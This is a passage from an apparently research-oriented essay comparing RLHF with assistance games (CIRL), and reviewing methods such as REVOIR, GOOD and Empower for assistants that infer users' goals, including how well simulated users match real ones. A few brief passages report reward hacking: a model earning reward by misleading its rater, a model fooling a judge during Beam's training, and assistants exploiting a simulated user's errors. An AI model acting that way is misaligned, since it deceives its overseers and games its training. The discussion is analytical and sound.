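A defender of the computational explanation can reasonably reply that developers need to keep Θ small and the human model crude mainly because solvers are slow. If solving took no compute, Θ could contain every goal that someone could describe in a paragraph, and a language model could supply both the prior and the simulated user. This proposal is serious today, but it was much less promising in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues were using a 774-million-parameter model whose supervised version often got the facts of a short post wrong.

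In the reverse thought experiment, the developer has a good set of goals, a prior, a reward function and a human model, but is not given a solver. The developer could still generate simulated conversations and train an approximate assistant on them. Laidlaw and colleagues did roughly this in Minecraft, though they needed a new algorithm, so computation was also an obstacle. But a developer with only the solver couldn't have started, which suggests that the lack of a description of users and their goals explains the choice better than the difficulty of computation does. This conclusion rests on the thought experiment, and no developer has reported making the choice for this reason.

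### Rival explanations

A rival explanation is that judging an output is easier than producing a good one. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed this in their research plan, with exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where answering takes no more work than checking the answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* likewise recommends RLHF for behavior that people find hard to demonstrate but easy to recognize. Ziegler and colleagues add that people found it hard to score outputs consistently on an absolute scale, which is a reason to have them compare outputs instead.

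Hadfield-Menell described supervised learning as a language for specifying goals. He said its great advantage is that many relatively unskilled people can "program" in it cheaply. Comparisons have the same advantage.

Unlike simplicity, this explains why developers went beyond demonstrations, but it doesn't explain why they passed over CIRL. The definition of a CIRL game allows the human to judge outputs, and Christiano and colleagues presented their 2017 method as a CIRL game in which she can only do that. So if judging is easy, it is also easy for the user of a CIRL robot.

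A second explanation does distinguish the two methods. A chatbot user's request already states much of her goal, and the more it reveals, the less the assistant gains from careful inference afterwards. Leike and colleagues note that stating a wish is far easier than demonstrating it. Filan suggested to Hadfield-Menell that if the human in a CIRL game has a keyboard, one solution is for her to write down her reward function and do nothing more.

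Chatbot users state their goals in prompts, which may have made CIRL less necessary for chatbots, but developers also didn't adopt it where people don't state their goals. A code completion tool, for example, has to guess what a programmer is trying to write. Yet Laidlaw and colleagues name GitHub Copilot, a widely used completion tool, as an assistant that can't ask for clarification when the task is ambiguous.

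Pretraining is a third possible explanation. The training data for a model pretrained on a large part of the internet includes many requests with suitable and unsuitable replies, so human judgments only have to select among behaviors the model has already learned. Xu and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100,000 bits of human data can greatly improve a pretrained model.

The sizes of the early datasets make this plausible. A choice among four texts carries at most two bits, so the 5,000 choices that Ziegler and colleagues used for each writing style carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. Even the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for *Llama 2* come to less than 180 kilobytes, if we count only which reply won. Pretraining uses trillions of bytes, so it must supply almost all of such a model's information about what people mean.

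Unlike simplicity, this explanation predicts that the same method should fail with a weak model and succeed with a strong one. Christiano's account fits that prediction. In mid-2017, he and Alec Radford tried the method on an older kind of language model, and the results weren't promising enough to continue. The method later worked with larger pretrained models, although the researchers had also changed other things by then. Pretraining could also have helped CIRL by providing a model of how people write, so it is a better explanation for the success of comparisons than for why CIRL wasn't adopted.

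A fourth possibility is that chatbot replies are unusually easy to score one at a time. A labeler can judge an answer about soup without knowing what happens next, which is rarely possible for a single step in Minecraft. If so, comparisons of single outputs should work worst where value builds up over many exchanges, a prediction that doesn't follow from simplicity alone. It would also explain why leaving out CIRL's planning did little harm at first, when developers trained on single prompts and replies.

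The movement of researchers between labs also helps explain the adoption. Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper, proposed reward modelling as a research direction while at DeepMind, and took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021. Geoffrey Irving started the team that fine-tuned OpenAI's language models, then left for DeepMind. Dario Amodei, who was Christiano's manager and persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start, now leads Anthropic. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's post refused to count Anthropic as independent evidence of RLHF's appeal because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

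These careers explain why the method appeared early at three particular laboratories, but they explain much less about its later spread. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), the guest named ChatGPT and Meta's Llama as users of RLHF, along with variants at Anthropic. Christiano doubts that the method depended on him at all. He believes that John Schulman's team, which he credits with building ChatGPT, would have done the same or something equally good without him, though this is a guess and he has a stake in the answer.

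The last rival explanation is that developers never had to choose between CIRL and human comparisons, because CIRL is a tool for analysis rather than a training method. Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool, which can show what a safe interaction would look like but not directly how to build one. Leike and colleagues similarly described CIRL as a formal model of reward modelling.

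Engineering simplicity explains much of why developers chose human comparisons when they did. But some of CIRL's inventors had broader aims for it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argued that the standard practice of giving machines a fixed objective would become untenable, and proposed a new model for AI development based on uncertainty about the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF for training assistants. CIRL began as a framework and became a competing method after RLHF was established.

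### Later methods as a test

An explanation written after the fact is easy to fit to a single event. DPO, AI feedback and automatic checks spread later, so their adoption is a partial test of each explanation.

| Explanation | DPO | AI feedback | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering simplicity | Fits well: fewer networks | Fits well: cheaper labels | Fits in part: no labelers, but much more reinforcement learning |
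| Judging is easier than producing | Fits: still uses judged pairs | Fits: models judge, often in pairs | Fits: checking an answer is easier than finding it |
| The prompt states the goal | No test | No test | Fits: the task has to be fully stated |
| Pretraining supplied the inference of intent | No test | Fits well: only a capable model can judge | No test |
| Outputs can be scored alone | Fits | Fits | Fits |
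| The same few researchers | Poor fit | No clear test | Poor fit: DeepSeek led the way |
| CIRL was only a framework | No test | No test | No test |

DPO is the best evidence that simplicity explains the adoption. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) presents it as a way to skip the reward model, and Meta's use of it for Llama 3 shows that developers did drop parts of the training process when they could keep most of the benefit without them.

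Developers later returned to reinforcement learning on a larger scale, however, once it improved results in mathematics and programming. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu and Yang, 2025) calls it a pivotal driving force in improving models' reasoning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists preference optimization as one strand among several, alongside process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, and training guided by verifiers. If ease had been the main consideration, DPO should have ended the use of reinforcement learning on language models, so the return to it supports the revised premise over the original one.

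*Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) recommends automated labeling as a cheaper and more efficient alternative to human work. Developers could have used language models in many other ways, such as simulating users, but many kept the pairwise format. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers had language models label pairs as their human annotators did, giving them nearly the same guidelines and up to eight judged pairs as examples.

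Automatic checks drop the comparison as well. Developers evidently didn't value human preferences for their own sake, and stopped using them wherever a program could judge the output. With DPO, AI feedback and automatic checks, developers decide beforehand what counts as a good output and don't need to predict how a user will behave. The test therefore favors two explanations, that outputs can be scored alone and that developers could do without a model of the user. It can't distinguish between them, because all three methods have both advantages.

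Training for longer interactions can begin to separate engineering simplicity from the lack of a usable human model as explanations, because a single output is no longer enough to judge success. For example, Reflection built simulated users when it trained Beam to use software tools, after language models had made such human models far easier to build. We would expect this if the lack of a usable human model had been a major obstacle to CIRL, but one developer's practice is weak evidence about why others made their choices years earlier.

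## Training language models to resolve uncertainty about the user's goal

Fixing the reward before use saves a lot of computation but rules out some useful behavior. Rohin Shah, first author of a 2020 paper that identified this behavior by comparing two designs, explained it on the podcast TalkRL. In reward learning, one module infers what the human wants and another uses the result to choose actions, while in assistance a single module does both.

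Both designs allow for uncertainty, because the reward learner can output a probability distribution over rewards. But only the assistant can make plans that depend on what it will learn later.

### What an assistant can do that a reward learner can't

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistant can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants, and finish the pie. A reward learner can't form this plan, because its acting module has no action for asking a question.

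Suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another, and Alice gets home in an hour. A reward learner that starts immediately has to guess the filling, so it finishes in two hours but has a 1/3 chance of making the right pie. If it waits to ask Alice before starting, it needs three hours. The assistant makes the crust while Alice is out and asks her about the filling when she gets home, so it always makes the right pie in two hours.

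An assistant can also limit its questions to those that matter for its plans. If the kitchen contains only apples, it has no reason to ask Alice about fruit. An assistant that tried only to learn as much as possible about her tastes might ask anyway.

The two designs become equivalent when the robot first learns what it can from the human through communication alone, and then acts without asking anything more. If Alice answered every question before the baking began, the robot would do just as well with separate modules. Conversations with a chatbot often don't have this form, because a user can read a draft and then say what is wrong with it.

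Shah also distinguishes how developers train a system from how it behaves. Training on human feedback can produce a system that behaves like an assistant in his sense. A chatbot could learn to write the parts of an essay that don't depend on a missing detail and ask about the rest, if the people judging its replies preferred this. Developers may therefore be able to recover the lost behavior without abandoning comparisons, but people would have to judge more than one reply at a time.

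### A recipe for a language-model assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper with a proposal for replacing RLHF in the training of language models. They report no experiment with it. The game would have these parts:

| Part of the game | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Actions | Messages from the user and the assistant, who take turns until the user ends the conversation |
| State | All previous messages |
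| Reward parameter θ | A description of a task in words, from a large dataset |
| Human model | A language model prompted to act as a person with that task, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats |
| Reward | Another language model's judgment of whether the conversation completed the task |

The game is easy to write down with messages as actions, but hard to solve. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10²³⁵ possible messages of 50 words. A pretrained model can propose sensible ones, but the developer still needs a way to find out which leads to the best conversation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, write that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't be applied to goals and interactions in natural language. The recipe doesn't specify a training algorithm. PPO learned almost nothing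 in Minecraft, though it might do better with a model that can already infer a lot from a request.

Describing tasks in words removes the need for a formal notation for goals, but the descriptions have to include details that a user cares about and doesn't mention at first. If a description is as short as an ordinary prompt, the simulated user can paste it into her first message, leaving the assistant nothing to infer. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expect the assistant to have the most reason to ask questions when a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages. Records of real chats can only partly supply such descriptions, because they show what users left out only where a user later corrected the assistant.

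Prompting a language model to play the user saves the developer from building a model of human behavior from scratch, which took recordings and a tree search even for Minecraft players. But the developer has to trust that the language model behaves like a real user, because the assistant will adapt to whatever the simulated user does, even if it is unrealistic.

The judge replaces human labelers and also addresses a known weakness of RLHF, that a model can earn reward by misleading the person who rates it. Since the judge has the task description, an assistant that only convinced the simulated user that it had succeeded would still score badly. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs she had missed. Judging against the goal removes the incentive to fool the user, but the assistant still has an incentive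 to fool the judge, as the model did in Reflection's first attempt to train Beam for helpfulness.

Of the four replacements, the hidden tests come closest to completely removing an obstacle. The other three mostly turn a problem of computation or notation into the question of whether a language model can substitute for a person.

### Giving a question credit for the answer that follows

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe without saying whether she eats meat. The chatbot assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting one kind of soup and 0.4 to her wanting the other. The right recipe is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, and having to read and answer a question subtracts 0.1 from that value. Answering immediately has an expected value of 0.6, while asking first has a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

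A labeler who compares single replies might give credit only for a recipe, so the question would score 0. Laidlaw and colleagues criticize single-turn training, citing 2024 work by Shani and colleagues on learning from preferences over several turns.

Several groups have fine-tuned models to ask questions by rewarding the replies that come afterwards. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, such methods include CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues, 2025), STaR-GATE (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024), and a method by Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) that models future turns of the conversation. In the soup example, such a method would continue the conversation past the question and score the resulting recipe. The question would then receive a score of 0.9, and training would make the model more likely to ask it.

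Looking further ahead changes which message earns more, but the trained model still has no explicit belief about the goal.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize two assumptions in this work. The methods typically treat the burden of a question as fixed, although a busy user may mind more than a patient one. STaR-GATE and the method of Zhang and colleagues also assume that the conversation ends once the assistant answers, so the user can't correct a mistake.

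Answering immediately can become better than asking if the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose a user who gets the wrong recipe can say so, which lowers the value by 0.1, and then receives the right one. Answering immediately is now worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, more than the 0.9 for asking, because she would have to answer a question every time but only has to correct the chatbot when it guesses wrong. If reading a wrong recipe lowers the value by another 0.2, answering immediately is worth 0.88, and asking is better again.

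### Deciding whether to ask during the conversation

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, an assistant that makes this calculation before each message and requires no training. They define a "conversational assistance game", in which the user's intent θ is a piece of text and the reward is the quality of the result minus the user's costs. They then fix a model of the user, which turns the game into an assistance POMDP.

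At each turn, REVOIR takes these steps:

1. A language model proposes a few hypotheses about what the user wants, five in the question-answering tests, and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores serve as an approximate belief.
2. It drafts possible questions. For each, it picks a hypothesis at random according to the belief, simulates the user's reply, updates the belief, and estimates how good its answer would then be.
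3. It estimates the value of answering now, including the value of a later correction if the user can make one.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than answering, after subtracting the costs to the user.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use scores stated by the language model where Bayes' rule uses the probability of the user's words under each hypothesis. They do this because the model's word probabilities are sensitive to irrelevant features such as typos and length. REVOIR doesn't need a complete list of goals in advance, because the language model generates the hypotheses as text during the conversation, but it can still miss the right goal.

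The first experiment used a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions. A simulated user knew the intended meaning of each question, and a language-model judge scored the final answer from 0 to 1. With two underlying models, REVOIR gave more accurate answers than ordinary prompting methods, which seldom asked clarifying questions. When the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's intent were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. This fits Shah's point about relevance, since a user's reply can reduce uncertainty without improving the result.

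When users could correct the answer, REVOIR was the most accurate method. In a test with a smaller model, it was also the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could make corrections. The other methods didn't account for the option of answering first and learning from the user's response.

Without REVOIR, increasing GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort raised accuracy only a little and unevenly, and above the "low" setting the model asked very few questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that it used the extra reasoning to compose its answer. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models, but these tests used small, inexpensive models, so the largest ones may behave differently.

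In the second experiment, the assistant did household tasks, such as preparing an omelet, for a user with unstated preferences (for non-dairy milk, for example). Its score was the share of her preferences that it satisfied. The main comparison was with ReflectionDPO, which Patel and colleagues (2025) had fine-tuned to ask questions so that it could better imitate an oracle that knew the preferences.

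| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| ReflectionDPO | About 44% | About 5 times as many as REVOIR with examples |
| REVOIR, without examples of other users | 49.5% to 51.5% | About 1/11 as many as an assistant that always asks |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56.0% to 58.8% | About 1/5 as many as ReflectionDPO |

Without examples, REVOIR satisfied almost as many preferences as the assistant that always asked, which shows that most of that assistant's questions were unnecessary. With examples, REVOIR did about six points better than that assistant. It can't have done so by asking more, so the gain must come largely from using the answers and examples better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also report that keeping separate beliefs about different kinds of preference helped substantially. The 13-to-15-point lead over ReflectionDPO therefore doesn't isolate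 the benefit of choosing questions well.

In the household tasks, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it began to cook, which put it at a disadvantage because the competing methods could ask at any time. This restriction also gave the problem the two-phase form in which, according to Shah, assistance and reward learning are equivalent. REVOIR chose its questions for their effect on the later plan, but it couldn't beat the eggs before asking about the milk. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave mixing questions with physical actions to future work. REVOIR also looks only one exchange ahead, so it may undervalue a question that is useful only together with a second one.

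### Goals that change, and assistants that don't infer them

In CIRL θ is fixed, but people's goals often change. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), co-authored by Hadfield-Menell, extends assistance games to open-ended preferences that change during a conversation. Its method, GOOD, uses a language model to generate and track hypotheses about the user's goals as she writes. The paper argues that current agents often commit to a confident assumption early in a conversation and fail to recover when it is wrong, because they don't reliably track uncertainty about what the user wants.

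A changing goal makes old evidence less reliable. If a user asked for a short report yesterday and adds three topics today, the assistant has to decide whether she still wants it short. If θ is fixed, both messages describe the same goal and the assistant has to reconcile them, but if θ can change, the second message may have replaced the first, and the assistant needs some model of how preferences change to tell whether it has.

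*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without inferring the programmer's goal. Its method, Empower, teaches the assistant to write only predictable code and leave the important decisions to the programmer. The method needs no feedback beyond existing human-written text. For each point in a file, it selects the longest continuation whose total probability under a language model stays above a threshold.

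Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. The running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.31, so the assistant learns to write three words and stop. In terms of Shah's example, it makes the crust and leaves the filling to Alice. This gives it one of the advantages of the assistant in that example with very little effort. But it never asks which filling she wants, so she has to do all the unpredictable work herself, even when one short answer would have let the assistant do it.

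### How closely simulated users match real ones

Training on simulated conversations and planning with them both depend on how well the simulated users represent real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users in customer-service tasks were wordier and more uniformly polite than people, and included more specific information. Only 1.0% of the messages from a user simulated by GPT-4o were short, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. Agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. They did better when most general-purpose language models simulated the user, and succeeded 77.8% of the time with the best of those models.

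This bias is especially damaging when training an assistant to resolve uncertainty, because a simulated user who volunteers every relevant fact at the start gives the assistant no chance to learn to ask questions.

An assistant that is too patient can make the opposite error and ask when it should answer. In the soup example, asking is worth 0.9 if the user always answers. But if more than 30% of users leave when they get a question instead of a recipe, asking is worth less than answering immediately. An assistant trained with a simulated user who never leaves would keep asking. This may be why Beam asks unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, a habit Reflection traced to Beam's training with simulated users.

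Another language model may not notice that a simulated user is unrealistic. *ToolTurns* (2026) had a model rate simulated users and a set of reference dialogues using the same instructions. The simulated users scored higher, at 0.851 against 0.772, but the paper warns against concluding that they were more human. Their conversations were longer, which the scoring favored, and the model rated cooperative, wordy messages as fluent. On clarity and awareness of context, which depend least on length, the two groups differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. Wordiness and cooperation are among the traits that distinguished simulated customers from real ones, so selecting simulated users by such a score could make them less realistic.

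Other results are more favorable to simulated users. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared them with people in almost identical conditions and found both similarities and significant differences. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants.

That conclusion doesn't automatically extend to training. An evaluation can still rank two assistants correctly if the simulated user inflates both their scores by about the same amount. But training rewards the assistant for scoring well with the simulated user, so the assistant will tend to learn to exploit the simulated user's errors.

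Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user that differed from its internal model of the user, and the method also held up when the simulated user was inattentive. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the judge's scoring in 41 of 57. But these checks concern the judgment of answers and don't show whether real people would reply to REVOIR's questions as the simulated user did. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real users an important next step.

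### Which of these methods solve an assistance game

In an assistance game, the reward must depend on a goal hidden from the assistant. Training on longer conversations doesn't by itself meet this condition. If labelers simply compare two whole dialogues, the developer is still fitting one score to human judgments of longer outputs.

REVOIR meets this condition and approximately solves its assistance POMDP by looking one exchange ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues' method would also meet the condition if someone implemented it. GOOD goes beyond the original definition by letting the goal change. Empower falls outside the definition because it has no hidden goal.

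Models fine-tuned to ask questions are harder to classify. When a simulated user has a secret goal and the final score depends on it, training for a high score is an attempt to solve an assistance POMDP by trial and error, even if the developer converts the scores into preference pairs. ReflectionDPO used such a setting, with hidden preferences and a user who answers questions about them, but it taught the model to imitate an oracle rather than maximize reward directly. An oracle that is given the preferences never has to decide whether a question is worth asking, which may be one reason the model asked so many.

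None of these methods solves the game for both players, since they all treat the user's way of writing as fixed. But a user who learns that her chatbot never asks questions may start putting every detail into her first message.
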